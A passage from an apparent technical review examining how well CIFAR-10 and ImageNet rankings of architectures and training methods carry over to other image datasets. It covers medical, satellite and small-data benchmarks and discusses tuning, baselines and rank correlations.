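The CIFAR-10 figures need more caution. AnyNetX networks halve the image's width and height four times, which reduces a 32-by-32-pixel picture to a 2-by-2 grid. The lowest CIFAR-10 error among the 500 was about 18%, while standard reference networks had 5% to 6%. Tuggener and colleagues tried a first layer made for CIFAR-10 that shrinks the image less, and separately tried training for 200 passes through the data instead of 30. Each change alone brought the lowest error below 10%.

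| CIFAR-10 set-up | ρ with ImageNet | ρ with a ten-class subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.104 | 0.450 |
| First layer made for CIFAR-10 | 0.230 | 0.619 |
| 200 passes | −0.233 | 0.139 |

They describe the relation to ImageNet as very similar in all three cases, but its sign changes. A check of 20 designs suggested that the CIFAR-10 ranking barely changed after 30 passes. That may be true, but two rankings with a correlation of 0.94 can still differ this much in how they relate to a third. The appendix doesn't compare the improved CIFAR-10 scores with the real-world datasets, so the direct CIFAR-10 correlations are available only for a set-up that few people would choose.

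In the ImageNot study, by contrast, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings matched, but its nine architectures spanned a decade of improvements and used different training settings. The 500 random designs differ mainly in how they distribute a fixed amount of computation. CIFAR-10 can be a poor guide to how best to distribute computation even if it is a good guide to differences like those among the nine architectures.

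### How class count changes the best depth and width

ImageNet has the most classes of the nine datasets and insects the second most, and the results on these two agree almost perfectly. Tuggener and colleagues therefore suspected that the number of classes affects which designs do well. To test this, they made versions of ImageNet with 100, 10, 5 and 2 randomly chosen classes and trained all 500 designs on each. The correlation with results on full ImageNet was 0.966 for 100 classes, 0.695 for 10, 0.305 for 5 and 0.147 for 2.

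They then looked at the total number of blocks in each network (its depth) and the total width of its stages. These compete for the same computation. The cost of a network is very roughly proportional to

number of blocks × width²

so doubling the blocks at a fixed cost means making them about 30% narrower. The table shows how each property correlates with error. A positive value means that networks with more of it made more mistakes.

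| Dataset | Classes | Depth and error | Width and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | −0.205 | −0.511 |
| Insects | 291 | −0.200 | −0.459 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 100 | −0.022 | −0.558 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.527 | −0.551 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 10 | 0.249 | −0.457 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.296 | −0.354 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | 0.527 | 0.101 |
| ImageNet, 5 classes | 5 | 0.510 | −0.338 |
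| ImageNet, 2 classes | 2 | 0.425 | −0.179 |
| Power lines | 2 | 0.742 | −0.001 |

With 1,000 classes, wide networks do better and depth helps slightly. As the number of classes falls, the advantage of width shrinks and depth starts to lower accuracy. The best ImageNet designs have at least ten blocks, while the best designs for power lines, natural scenes and CIFAR-100 have fewer. Choosing designs by their ImageNet score therefore favours deep networks, which do badly on power lines.

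CIFAR-100 doesn't fit this account completely. It has as many classes as the 100-class version of ImageNet and almost the same relation between width and error, but adding depth increases error on CIFAR-100 and makes no difference on the ImageNet subset. CIFAR-100's small images may be the reason. The three datasets with negative ImageNet correlations also have images no more than 150 pixels across. Although the reef dataset has nine classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, their correlations with ImageNet are 0.476 and −0.104, respectively.

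Matching the class count nevertheless improved the predictions. Tuggener and colleagues paired each target dataset with an ImageNet version that had a similar number of classes, and report that the average correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.507, though the values they list average 0.500. The correlation rose from 0.476 to 0.811 for the reef dataset, from −0.104 to 0.450 for CIFAR-10, and from −0.436 to 0.294 for power lines. For skin lesions it rose only from 0.517 to 0.608, still below the 0.669 for CIFAR-100.

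Removing classes also removes images, so some of the improvement could come from the smaller dataset. As a control, the researchers made a version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes but only ten images of each, which is about as many images in total as the ten-class version has.

| Target dataset | ρ with full ImageNet | ρ with 1,000 classes, 10 images each | ρ with 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
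| CIFAR-10 | −0.104 | 0.171 | 0.450 |
| Natural scenes | −0.380 | −0.215 | 0.186 |
| Power lines | −0.436 | −0.184 | 0.103 |

The paper calls the effect of size minor, but shrinking the dataset without removing classes produced between 29% and 50% of the gain. This control is also weak because the networks learned very little from ten images per class, with error rates mostly between 90% and 97.5%.

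The results for the smallest subsets are also noisy. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so if the researchers tested on those, the two-class scores are based on only 100 images. An error of 10% would then have a standard error of three percentage points, and most of the designs had errors between 5% and 20%. This noise probably explains some of the fall in correlation from 0.966 to 0.147. The researchers also made only one random choice of classes for each subset size.

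Cao, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Class Arena*, avoided that last problem by drawing five random sets of classes for each number of classes. They trained ResNets of several sizes on subsets of ImageNet with 2 to 1,000 classes. Larger ResNets did better with many classes, but not reliably with only a few. This supports the idea that class count affects the choice of architecture, although here too the subsets with fewer classes had fewer images.

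Other evidence that the best width depends on the dataset comes from neural architecture search, in which a program looks for good designs automatically. *NATS-Bench* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trained two collections of small networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 120-class version of ImageNet with images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. One collection had 15,625 networks that differed in how their layers connect, and the other had 32,768 with the same connections but different widths in five layers. Rankings were broadly consistent across the three datasets when the connections varied, but quite different when the widths did.

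Agreement also fell sharply when Dong and colleagues kept only the best designs. Some of that drop must come from random variation between training runs. Among the top 20% of connection patterns, the ranking from a single run had a Kendall's τ of only 0.70 to 0.77 with the ranking from averaged runs on the same dataset, so 12% to 15% of pairs changed order.

### Is searching on ImageNet worse than random search?

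Tuggener and colleagues conclude from the negative correlations that searching for an architecture on ImageNet is worse than random search when the target dataset is power lines, natural scenes or CIFAR-10. They didn't run such a search, but the correlations suggest its likely result if the scores are roughly normal. The best of 500 designs on ImageNet would score about three standard deviations above the ImageNet average. It would typically beat about 8% of the designs on power lines and about 37% on CIFAR-10, while a design picked at random would beat 50% on average.

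The claim is therefore reasonable for power lines and natural scenes when networks are trained from scratch. In the scatterplots, some of the best ImageNet designs also do extremely badly on these datasets. The claim is fragile for CIFAR-10, because the correlation became positive once the networks had a suitable first layer.

But random search usually means trying several random designs on the target dataset and keeping the best, which is harder to beat than a single random pick. The best of ten would be about 1.5 standard deviations above average on the target. The best of 500 designs on ImageNet would do equally well if the correlation between ImageNet and target accuracy were about 0.5, roughly what it is for the reef and skin-lesion images. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy would therefore only tie with ten random tries on those two datasets, but it would still win easily on insects.

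### Short training and plain augmentation

The networks trained for only ten passes through the data on ImageNet and 20 or 30 on the other datasets, with flipping and cropping as the only augmentation. They were far from their best, with top-5 errors on ImageNet of roughly 30% to 80%. (Top-5 error is the share of images whose true class isn't among the network's five best guesses.) Because training was so short, the networks' ranking partly reflects how fast they learn.

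To check this, the researchers trained the five best and five worst designs on power lines and natural scenes for five times as long. The order hardly changed. But designs from opposite ends of a ranking are the least likely to change places, and the check provides little evidence about the 490 in between.

Each design had only one training run per dataset. Retraining two designs 250 times each on CIFAR-10 gave errors that barely overlapped, so random variation between runs doesn't dominate the overall ranking. But those two designs were 2.6 points apart, and the leading designs are probably much closer together.

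The researchers also asked whether deep networks did badly on some datasets because they overfitted, or memorized the training images. They found that the deeper networks had higher errors on the training images too, which rules out overfitting and suggests that these networks were hard to train with this basic recipe. More careful tuning, of the kind Fang and colleagues did for every network, might make depth less harmful and change the rankings.

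The study is also limited to small networks that require similar amounts of computation, so it can't show whether CIFAR accuracy predicts the benefit of a larger network. It leaves out vision transformers, and it provides no evidence about training methods because every design used the same training recipe.

### What pretraining changed

Tuggener and colleagues repeated the experiment with all 500 designs pretrained on ImageNet, leaving out only the concrete images. The correlation with ImageNet rose from 0.517 to 0.828 for skin lesions, from 0.476 to 0.777 for reefs and from −0.380 to 0.765 for natural scenes. For power lines, where nearly all the pretrained designs had very small errors, it rose from −0.436 to −0.031. It hardly changed for insects, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. The correlation increased most where pretraining had reduced the errors most, probably because a network that had learned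 ImageNet well started with better features.

For CIFAR-10, the correlation after pretraining was −0.091, although Kornblith and Fang found that networks that do better on ImageNet also do better on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning. The small size of CIFAR images is a likely explanation, since these networks downsample them until almost no spatial detail is left.

Pretraining doesn't always increase agreement. In Ke and colleagues' chest X-ray study, ρ with ImageNet was close to zero with or without pretraining. Their networks were established architectures with good ImageNet scores, as were most of Fang's. The 500 random designs had learned very different amounts from ImageNet, so their starting features differed far more. The correlation of 0.83 for skin lesions could be much weaker among the pretrained networks a clinic would consider, as it was for melanoma in Fang's study.

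## Small-data training methods compared on CIFAR, skin-lesion and satellite images

Fang, with 19 networks, and Tuggener, with 500 designs, mainly tested architectures. In *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022), Brigato, Barz and colleagues also tested training methods. They trained models from scratch using ten published methods for learning from a few dozen images per class, and tuned each method separately on each of five datasets, including CIFAR-10 photographs, skin lesions and satellite images.

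Researchers mostly develop small-data training methods on web photographs. Brigato and colleagues reviewed 26 papers on these methods from 2015 to 2021 and found that 14 used CIFAR-10, usually cut down to a small sample. Seven used ImageNet and five used CIFAR-100.

### Replacing CIFAR-10's near-copies

The comparison used ciFAIR-10, a version of CIFAR-10 in which Barz and Denzler replaced the test images that had near-copies. They trained a small network on the CIFAR training images and used its internal outputs to find the most similar training image for each test image. One person then checked the pairs in order, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 in a row showed different scenes. The search found 286 duplicates between the CIFAR-10 test and training sets and 39 within the test set. Most were the same shot with different colours, scaling or position. The replacements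 came from Tiny Images, and Barz and Denzler compared each one with its three closest matches in CIFAR before accepting it.

Near-copies of training images in the test sets could have distorted the ranking, because a large network can memorize more images than a small one. When Barz and Denzler replaced the near-copies and retested six architectures, error rates rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, only a Wide ResNet and a DenseNet swapped places, and their error rates had differed by just 0.01 points before the replacement.

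The duplicates should matter even less in the small-data comparison, which used 500 of the 50,000 training images. A random 1% sample would contain near-copies of only about three test images, so results on ciFAIR-10 should also apply to CIFAR-10.

### Twelve entries tuned on every dataset

The training sets for ciFAIR-10 and EuroSAT each had 50 images per class, or 500 in total. ISIC 2018, with seven kinds of skin lesion, had 560 images. The other two datasets were 600 pages of medieval manuscripts, sorted by style of script, and 5,994 photographs of 200 bird species. Because no network was pretrained, the researchers could use all 13 of EuroSAT's spectral bands. In a preliminary test, using all 13 raised accuracy by 9.5% over using only red, green and blue.

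They tuned the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and any method-specific settings by training on about 60% of each training set and validating on the rest, with 250 trials on ciFAIR-10 and EuroSAT and 100 on the other datasets. They then trained on the whole training set and scored the network on separate test images. They did this for three different samples of training images (for the birds, three searches on the same images), with ten runs each. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, so a rare skin disease counts as much as a common one.

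The twelve tuned entries are eleven specialised ones, including two versions of the cosine loss, and a baseline, which is an ordinary network trained with the standard cross-entropy loss.

| Method | What it changes | ciFAIR-10 | ISIC 2018 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Networks | builds filters from fixed cosine patterns | 58.00 | 69.70 | 91.98 |
| Distilling Visual Priors | first learns from the same images without labels | 57.80 | 62.39 | 88.96 |
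| T-vMF Similarity | loss that groups each class more tightly | 56.75 | 64.60 | 88.50 |
| OLÉ | loss that pushes classes into separate directions | 55.19 | 62.80 | 90.29 |
| Cross-entropy, tuned | nothing | 55.18 | 64.49 | 90.58 |
| Full Convolution | treats image borders differently | 54.64 | 57.34 | 89.47 |
| Deep Hybrid Networks | replaces early layers with fixed wavelet filters | 53.84 | 62.06 | 88.77 |
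| Dual Selective Kernel Networks | gives each block two branches | 53.84 | 63.41 | 91.09 |
| Cosine loss + cross-entropy | combines two losses | 52.77 | 63.17 | 89.65 |
| Cosine loss | ignores the length of feature vectors | 52.39 | 62.42 | 88.53 |
| Gradient penalty | discourages sensitivity to small image changes | 51.90 | 60.21 | 81.50 |
| Auxiliary Learning | adds a second task with generated labels | 51.84 | 61.70 | 80.92 |
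| Cross-entropy, untuned | default learning rate and weight decay | 46.52 | 57.33 | 83.48 |

EuroSAT is a more useful test here than in Fang's study, where nearly all the networks scored above 98.5%. With only 500 training images, the tuned entries range from 81% to 92%.

### How far the rankings agree

Brigato and colleagues did not report correlations between datasets, but their table contains what is needed to calculate them. For ciFAIR-10 and ISIC, the squared rank differences of the twelve tuned entries add up to 124.5, which gives

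ρ = 1 − (6 × 124.5) / (12 × 143) = 0.56

The same calculation for the other datasets gives these values of Spearman's ρ:

| Ranking used as the guide | ρ with ISIC 2018 | ρ with EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|
| ciFAIR-10 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Birds | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Manuscripts | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ISIC 2018 | – | 0.59 |

ciFAIR-10 is therefore about as good a guide to skin lesions and to satellite images as these two are to each other. Counting pairs gives the same picture. ciFAIR-10 and ISIC order 18 of the 66 pairs of entries differently, and so do ciFAIR-10 and EuroSAT, and ISIC and EuroSAT. That is 27% of pairs in each case. A hospital that chose its method by results on satellite images would do no better, on this evidence, than one that used CIFAR.

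With twelve entries, the 95% interval for a ρ of 0.56 runs from about 0 to 0.86, though the Fisher transformation used to calculate it is only approximate for ranks. The data are consistent with anything from almost no relation to a strong one, and they can't establish that the bird images are a better guide than ciFAIR-10.

Any real difference may come from the network rather than the images. Brigato and colleagues used a 16-layer Wide ResNet for ciFAIR-10 and a ResNet-50 for everything else, so comparing ciFAIR-10 with another dataset changes both the images and the backbone, the network to which each method is applied. A method that suits one backbone better than the other would lower the correlation even if the images made no difference.

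*Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the comparison, gives some support to this explanation. It had ten tuned entries, one sample of training images per dataset, and a version of ImageNet with 50 images per class, trained with a ResNet-50. Based on its scores, the ImageNet ranking has a ρ of 0.83 with ISIC and 0.63 with EuroSAT, compared with 0.60 and 0.38 for ciFAIR-10. But ImageNet also has larger images and a hundred times as many classes than ciFAIR-10, so the backbone is one of several possible reasons for the difference. ISIC and EuroSAT shared a backbone but had a ρ of 0.30 with each other in that version.

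Four of the ten methods change the architecture. Excluding them leaves eight entries that test training methods alone, although one of them, Distilling Visual Priors, also involves a separate round of training. For these eight, ρ is 0.55 between ciFAIR-10 and ISIC, 0.52 between ciFAIR-10 and EuroSAT, and 0.57 between ISIC and EuroSAT. These values are close to those for all twelve entries, so there is no sign that CIFAR is a better or worse guide to training methods than to small changes of architecture. The interval for eight entries is even wider, from about −0.25 to 0.90.

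### Three entries that produce most of the agreement

Harmonic Networks came first on all five datasets. Auxiliary Learning and the gradient penalty had the two lowest averages. Removing these three entries changes the correlations a lot.

| Datasets compared | ρ, all 12 | ρ, middle 9 | Pairs ordered differently, middle 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ciFAIR-10 and ISIC 2018 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 15 of 36 |
| ciFAIR-10 and EuroSAT | 0.56 | −0.05 | 18 of 36 |
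| ISIC 2018 and EuroSAT | 0.59 | 0.22 | 15 of 36 |

Thirty of the original 66 pairs include at least one of the three removed entries. The order within these pairs differs between ciFAIR-10 and ISIC in only three cases, and between ciFAIR-10 and EuroSAT in none. Among the middle nine entries, the order on ciFAIR-10 barely predicts the order on EuroSAT. The differences among these nine are not trivial, since their ISIC scores range from 57.3% to 64.6%.

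This drop alone is not enough to conclude that CIFAR can't rank ordinary methods. Some of it was bound to happen, because the three entries were chosen for removal based on their results. Like method E in the invented example, they do very well or very badly on every dataset and so make the rankings agree.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for normally distributed scores. Suppose two sets of scores have equal spread and a correlation of r, and someone removes the methods with the highest and lowest averages of the two. The averages now vary less, while the differences between a method's two scores vary as much as before. If the variance of the averages shrinks to a fraction k of its old value, the correlation among the remaining methods is

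r' = (k(1 + r) − (1 − r)) / (k(1 + r) + (1 − r))

Removing the top twelfth and the bottom sixth, as here, makes k about 0.38, so with r = 0.56, r' is about 0.15. The drop to values between −0.05 and 0.22 is therefore roughly what we would expect if the relation between the datasets were the same for good, average and bad methods.

Removing entries for a reason unrelated to their scores does not automatically have this effect. Removing the four architectures barely changed the correlations, even though Harmonic Networks was one of them.

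A test on ciFAIR-10 would still have ruled out Auxiliary Learning with little compute. That method trained about six times more slowly than the baseline. The ciFAIR-10 ranking is little help for choosing among the middle nine methods.

### What choosing by the CIFAR score would have cost

Harmonic Networks performed best on ciFAIR-10, and also on ISIC (skin lesions) and EuroSAT (satellite images). Distilling Visual Priors, which came second on ciFAIR-10, would have been a much worse choice for the other two datasets.

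| Rank on ciFAIR-10 | Method | Points below the best on ISIC | Points below the best on EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmonic Networks | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | Distilling Visual Priors | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | T-vMF Similarity | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | OLÉ | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 5 | Cross-entropy, tuned | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| | Average of all 12 | 6.8 | 3.6 |

On skin lesions, the runner-up is 2.1 points below the tuned baseline and slightly worse than an entry picked at random. Its first stage of training alone took 16,000 passes through the ISIC images, while most of the other methods needed 500 in total.

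Distilling Visual Priors came second on ciFAIR-10, only 0.2 points behind first place. Brigato and colleagues found that every result but one in their table was significantly worse than the best on the same dataset, and the exception is presumably this one. A slightly different sample of images could have put Distilling Visual Priors first.

In the 2021 version of the comparison, the tuned baseline led on ciFAIR-10 with 58.2%, followed by T-vMF Similarity with 57.5% and Harmonic Networks with 56.5%. Choosing the ciFAIR-10 winner would have meant using the baseline and losing 3.2 points on ISIC and 1.8 on EuroSAT. With three samples of training images instead of one, the baseline's ciFAIR-10 score fell to 55.2% and Harmonic Networks moved ahead. The large benefit of picking the CIFAR winner in 2022 was therefore partly luck.

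The plain cosine loss scores in the 2022 table may not be comparable with the rest. They match the 2021 scores to two decimals on all five datasets, so they probably come from a single sample of images. Leaving them out changes each of the three main correlations by at most 0.07.

For skin lesions, pretraining helped more than any specialised method. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned with ordinary cross-entropy scored 75.9% on ISIC, 6.2 points above Harmonic Networks. On EuroSAT it scored 94.2%, 2.2 points above Harmonic Networks, even though it could use only three of the 13 spectral bands. On the manuscripts it scored 2.0 points below the best method trained from scratch.

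### Gains that came from an untuned baseline

Tuning the baseline raised its accuracy by 7.2 points on ISIC, 7.1 on EuroSAT and 8.7 on ciFAIR-10. Switching from the tuned baseline to Harmonic Networks added less on the two real-world datasets, with further gains of 5.2 points on ISIC and 1.4 on EuroSAT. The untuned baseline used a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, which are common values for large datasets. Weight decay shrinks the network's weights during training to limit overfitting, and small datasets seem to need much more of it. In one of the searches, the best weight decay was 0.005 for ciFAIR-10, 0.042 for ISIC and 0.063 for EuroSAT, so even a value tuned on CIFAR would have been far too low for the other two.

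The papers that introduced the specialised methods often compared them with weak baselines. In four cases, Brigato and colleagues could compare their own scores with published ones for the same kind of network. The CIFAR tests used 50 training images per class, and the bird tests used the full training set.

| Method | Images | Published baseline | Published method | Retuned baseline | Retuned method |
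|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks | CIFAR | 46.5 | 54.7 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| Harmonic Networks | CIFAR | 52.2 | 58.4 | 55.2 | 58.0 |
| Auxiliary Learning | birds | 37.2 | 44.5 | 65.8 | 56.0 |
| Cosine loss | birds | 51.9 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 66.9 |

Each method originally beat its published baseline by at least six points. After retuning, only Harmonic Networks was still ahead, and its lead fell from 6.2 points to 2.8. The training samples and procedures were not identical, so the individual differences are approximate. But three of the four methods scored within about one point of their published results, while all four baselines rose by 3 to 29 points, which suggests that the leads shrank mainly because the baselines improved.

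Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler had proposed the cosine loss themselves. In their original experiments, they tuned the learning rate for both the cosine loss and cross-entropy but kept the weight decay at a small fixed value, which favoured their method. In a later grid search on ciFAIR-10, the cosine loss beat cross-entropy at six of the eight weight decay values, and cross-entropy performed strongly only when both learning rate and weight decay were tuned.

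Weak baselines can also make gains on CIFAR appear to carry over to other datasets. All eleven specialised entries beat the untuned baseline on ciFAIR-10, all eleven beat it on ISIC (one of them by 0.01 points), and nine beat it on EuroSAT. Only three beat the tuned baseline by more than 0.01 points on ciFAIR-10. Of those three, Harmonic Networks is also clearly ahead on ISIC and EuroSAT, T-vMF Similarity is ahead by 0.1 points on ISIC but behind on EuroSAT, and Distilling Visual Priors is behind on both.

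Undertuned baselines are still a problem in other parts of machine learning. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a variant of Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a network's weights during training, and attributes most of the variant's advantage to a difference in tuning. It defines the "survival" of a gain as the gain over a tuned baseline divided by the gain over an untuned one. By a similar calculation, Harmonic Networks keeps about 45% of its published gain on CIFAR, and the other three methods in the table keep none of theirs.

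### Better settings for the plain baseline

Even the tuned baseline fell well short of what cross-entropy can achieve. In *No Data Augmentation?*, Brigato and Mougiakakou (2023) trained ordinary Wide ResNets on 500 CIFAR images and raised accuracy on ciFAIR-10 from 53.3% to 66.5%. Harmonic Networks, the best method in the 2022 comparison, had reached 58.0%. Most of the improvement came from making the network 22 times wider, with smaller gains from better settings and from training three times as long.

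Their first experiment shows how unreliable tuning is with so few images. Holding out 40% of the training set leaves 200 validation images, on which an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points. Of the 100 combinations of learning rate and weight decay they tried, the one with the best validation accuracy, 52.5%, scored 53.3% on the test set. Another scored 59.8% on the test set but only 45.0% in validation, so nobody would have chosen it. The same problem probably affected the 2022 ranking. The cosine loss scored about five points more at its best grid setting than in the main table, and five points on ciFAIR-10 would have moved it from tenth place to third. The grid score is somewhat inflated, because the test images were used to choose the settings.

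To avoid relying on a small validation set, Brigato and Mougiakakou chose settings without one. Among the settings that let the network classify every training image correctly, they picked those that gave the smallest weights early in training. This raised the narrow network's test accuracy from 53.3% to 56.9%.

In *Twin*, Brigato and Mougiakakou (2024) developed the idea into a general procedure. It trains a network for each combination of learning rate and weight decay in a grid. If any networks classify more than 99% of the training images correctly, it selects the one with the smallest weights from that group. Otherwise, it selects the network with the lowest training loss. Over 37 combinations of dataset and architecture, its results were on average within 1.28% of those obtained by using test scores to choose the settings.

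The experiments covered 20 datasets, including 11 from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. They compared ways of choosing settings, so they don't show whether CIFAR ranks other training methods correctly on medical images. With the new procedure, a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy scored 68.8% on ISIC, up from 64.5% in the 2022 comparison. That is less than a point below Harmonic Networks, which might also have improved with better settings. On EuroSAT, the ResNet-50's score fell from 90.6% to 89.2%.

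## Methods for scarce labels on CIFAR and on medical images

The methods that Brigato and colleagues compared learn only from labelled images. Hospitals usually have far more images than labels, because labelling takes expert time. *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) puts the median pay of an American radiologist at $219 an hour, and outlining the brain tumours in one patient's scans takes about an hour. Semi-supervised and self-supervised learning reduce the number of labels needed by also training on unlabelled images, and active learning does so by picking the images most worth labelling. Researchers commonly test semi-supervised and self-supervised methods on CIFAR-10, and most published active-learning experiments use CIFAR or MNIST.

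### Learning from unlabelled images

A semi-supervised method trains one network on both kinds of image at once, minimising

total loss = λ₁ × (loss on labelled images) + λ₂ × (loss on unlabelled images)

The methods differ mainly in the loss they use for unlabelled images. In pseudo-labelling, the network predicts a class for each unlabelled image and treats the prediction as a true label if its confidence is high enough. FixMatch takes the prediction from a lightly altered copy of the image and trains the network to give the same prediction on a heavily altered copy.

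For each unlabeled image, MixMatch guesses a probability for each class rather than a single label. It sharpens the network's predicted probabilities, for example by squaring and rescaling them, so that 60% against 40% becomes 69% against 31%. It then blends pairs of images and their labels or guesses, and trains the network to predict the blended label from the blended image.

Self-supervised methods first train a network without labels. SimCLR, for example, trains the network to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. The labelled images then serve only to train a classifier on those outputs.

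### Thirteen methods on four medical datasets

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification*, compared six semi-supervised and seven self-supervised methods with three baselines that used only the labelled images.

| Dataset | Task | Labelled training images | Validation images | Unlabelled images | Hours per run |
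|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | nine types of colorectal tissue | 450 | 450 | 89,546 | 25 |
| TissueMNIST | eight types of kidney cell | 400 | 400 | 165,066 | 50 |
| TMED-2 | four ultrasound views of the heart | 1,660 | 235 | 353,500 | 100 |
| AIROGS | signs of glaucoma in eye photographs | 600 | 600 | 94,242 | 100 |

Every method got the same number of hours on one Nvidia A100. A program drew hyperparameters at random and trained a network until its validation score stopped improving. It then drew new hyperparameters and trained again, until the time ran out. The researchers ran this search five times per method, and the whole study took more than 20,000 GPU hours.

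The validation sets were never larger than the training sets. The earlier USB benchmark tuned methods for TissueMNIST on 23,640 labelled validation images while training on 80 or 400, a split that nobody short of labels would choose. In this study, test scores rose for all the methods as tuning went on, although some researchers had doubted that tuning on a small validation set was worth the effort.

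The next table gives each method's gain in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, over the best labelled-only baseline. Only methods that looked competitive or representative on the other datasets were tested on AIROGS.

| Method | Type | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST | TMED-2 | AIROGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | semi | 12.4 | 3.7 | −0.2 | 5.7 |
| FixMatch | semi | 9.3 | 2.9 | 0.2 | −4.5 |
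| FlexMatch | semi | 11.1 | 4.5 | −1.1 | −4.2 |
| CoMatch | semi | 14.1 | 0.2 | −3.0 | – |
| Mean Teacher | semi | −1.6 | −1.9 | −1.2 | – |
| Pseudo-labelling | semi | 0.6 | −1.4 | −4.4 | −3.2 |
| DINO | self | 12.6 | 6.5 | −3.4 | −3.8 |
| BYOL | self | 12.1 | 6.2 | −6.0 | 0.9 |
| SimCLR | self | 11.0 | 5.9 | −7.8 | 1.6 |
| Barlow Twins | self | 11.2 | 2.2 | −1.9 | – |
| SwAV | self | 8.4 | 4.3 | −10.1 | – |
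| MoCo | self | 7.9 | 4.4 | −18.8 | – |
| SimSiam | self | 1.9 | 2.1 | −11.6 | – |

MixMatch came first only on AIROGS, but it was the one method that never fell more than a point below the baseline. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend it as the most reliable choice. Its lead of 4.1 points on AIROGS is large compared with the test set's standard error of about 0.9 points. But the AIROGS validation set has only 60 images with glaucoma, which gives a standard error of about three points. The search may therefore have missed better settings for some methods.

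The methods' rankings are not very consistent across the medical datasets. Spearman's ρ for these gains across the 13 methods is 0.47 between PathMNIST and TissueMNIST, 0.30 between PathMNIST and TMED-2, and −0.21 between TissueMNIST and TMED-2. The intervals are wide because there are only 13 methods, and all three include zero.

If the rankings of methods on two target datasets have a correlation of c, no benchmark's ranking can have a correlation above √((1 + c)/2) with both. For TissueMNIST and TMED-2, that limit is 0.63, so even the best possible benchmark would have mispredicted part of the ranking on at least one of them.

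Much of the disagreement comes from the self-supervised methods, which did well on kidney cells and badly on heart ultrasound. The unlabelled TMED-2 images include views outside the four classes, whereas most experiments of this kind create unlabelled images by hiding the labels of an existing dataset. Huang and colleagues suspect that these extra views are why so few methods helped on TMED-2, but they didn't test this. They also froze the self-supervised networks while training the classifier, so training on the labels couldn't improve poor features.

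### The CIFAR-10 order and the CIFAR-10 settings

Huang and colleagues give no CIFAR-10 accuracies for the 13 methods, so their results don't give a correlation with the CIFAR-10 ranking. They do note that their results conflict with USB, which ranks FixMatch and FlexMatch well above MixMatch. After their tuning, MixMatch beat each of the other two on three of the four medical datasets.

The difference between web photographs and medical images may not fully explain this, because USB itself includes TissueMNIST, a medical dataset, and was also tuned very differently. The researchers also took the hyperparameters that each method's inventors had published for CIFAR-10 and used them unchanged on three of the medical datasets. The results suggest that tuning matters a great deal.

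| Method | PathMNIST, tuned | PathMNIST, CIFAR-10 settings | TMED-2, tuned | TMED-2, CIFAR-10 settings | AIROGS, tuned | AIROGS, CIFAR-10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 82.2 | 73.5 | 94.7 | 74.7 | 77.1 | training diverged |
| FixMatch | 79.1 | 79.7 | 95.1 | 95.7 | 66.9 | 65.5 |
| FlexMatch | 80.9 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 67.2 | 74.5 |

With the CIFAR-10 settings, FixMatch and FlexMatch beat MixMatch on all three datasets, as they did in USB. With them, MixMatch dropped from third to tenth among the 13 methods on PathMNIST and from second to twelfth on TMED-2. Someone who tested the methods on medical images without retuning them would have concluded that the USB order carried over and rejected MixMatch, which turned out to be the most reliable method. Inadequate tuning also distorted the comparisons that Brigato and colleagues examined, where undertuned baselines made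 new methods look better than they were.

The two columns for each dataset aren't strictly comparable. The runs with CIFAR-10 settings needed no tuning, so the researchers added the validation images to the training set, which doubled the number of labels for PathMNIST and AIROGS. That may be why CoMatch reached 86.4% on PathMNIST with these settings, more than any tuned method. This left no validation images for deciding when to stop training, and test accuracy could differ by more than five points between consecutive passes through the data.

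The researchers also transferred the best settings from TissueMNIST, a medical dataset, but the CIFAR-10 settings did better in 19 of the 33 comparisons.

MixMatch's lead may also depend on the fixed time budget. It uses 64 unlabelled images per training step, compared with 448 for FixMatch, and on AIROGS Huang and colleagues tested 111 combinations of settings for MixMatch and 59 for FixMatch. Their main hypothesis is that this speed explains MixMatch's success. If they are right, a laboratory with more computing time would see a smaller lead. Starting from ImageNet weights also changed the order somewhat. On PathMNIST, FixMatch gained about five points and joined CoMatch at the top, with MixMatch a few points behind.

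### Confidence thresholds and rare classes

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, while nine out of ten AIROGS photographs show no glaucoma. This imbalance could hurt methods with a confidence threshold, because a network may pass the threshold mainly when it predicts "healthy", and then train on more and more healthy eyes. In this study, FixMatch, CoMatch and pseudo-labelling used a threshold of 95%, while FlexMatch started at 95% and adjusted the threshold for each class. MixMatch has no threshold and uses every prediction.

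This is a conjecture. Huang and colleagues left the threshold at 95% throughout and never varied the class balance separately. Their scores fit the idea only in part:

- On AIROGS, the three tested methods with a threshold scored 3.2 to 4.5 points below the baseline, while MixMatch gained 5.7. But DINO, which has no threshold, lost 3.8.
- TissueMNIST is nearly as unbalanced, with 128 training images in its largest class and 15 in its smallest, yet FlexMatch beat MixMatch there.
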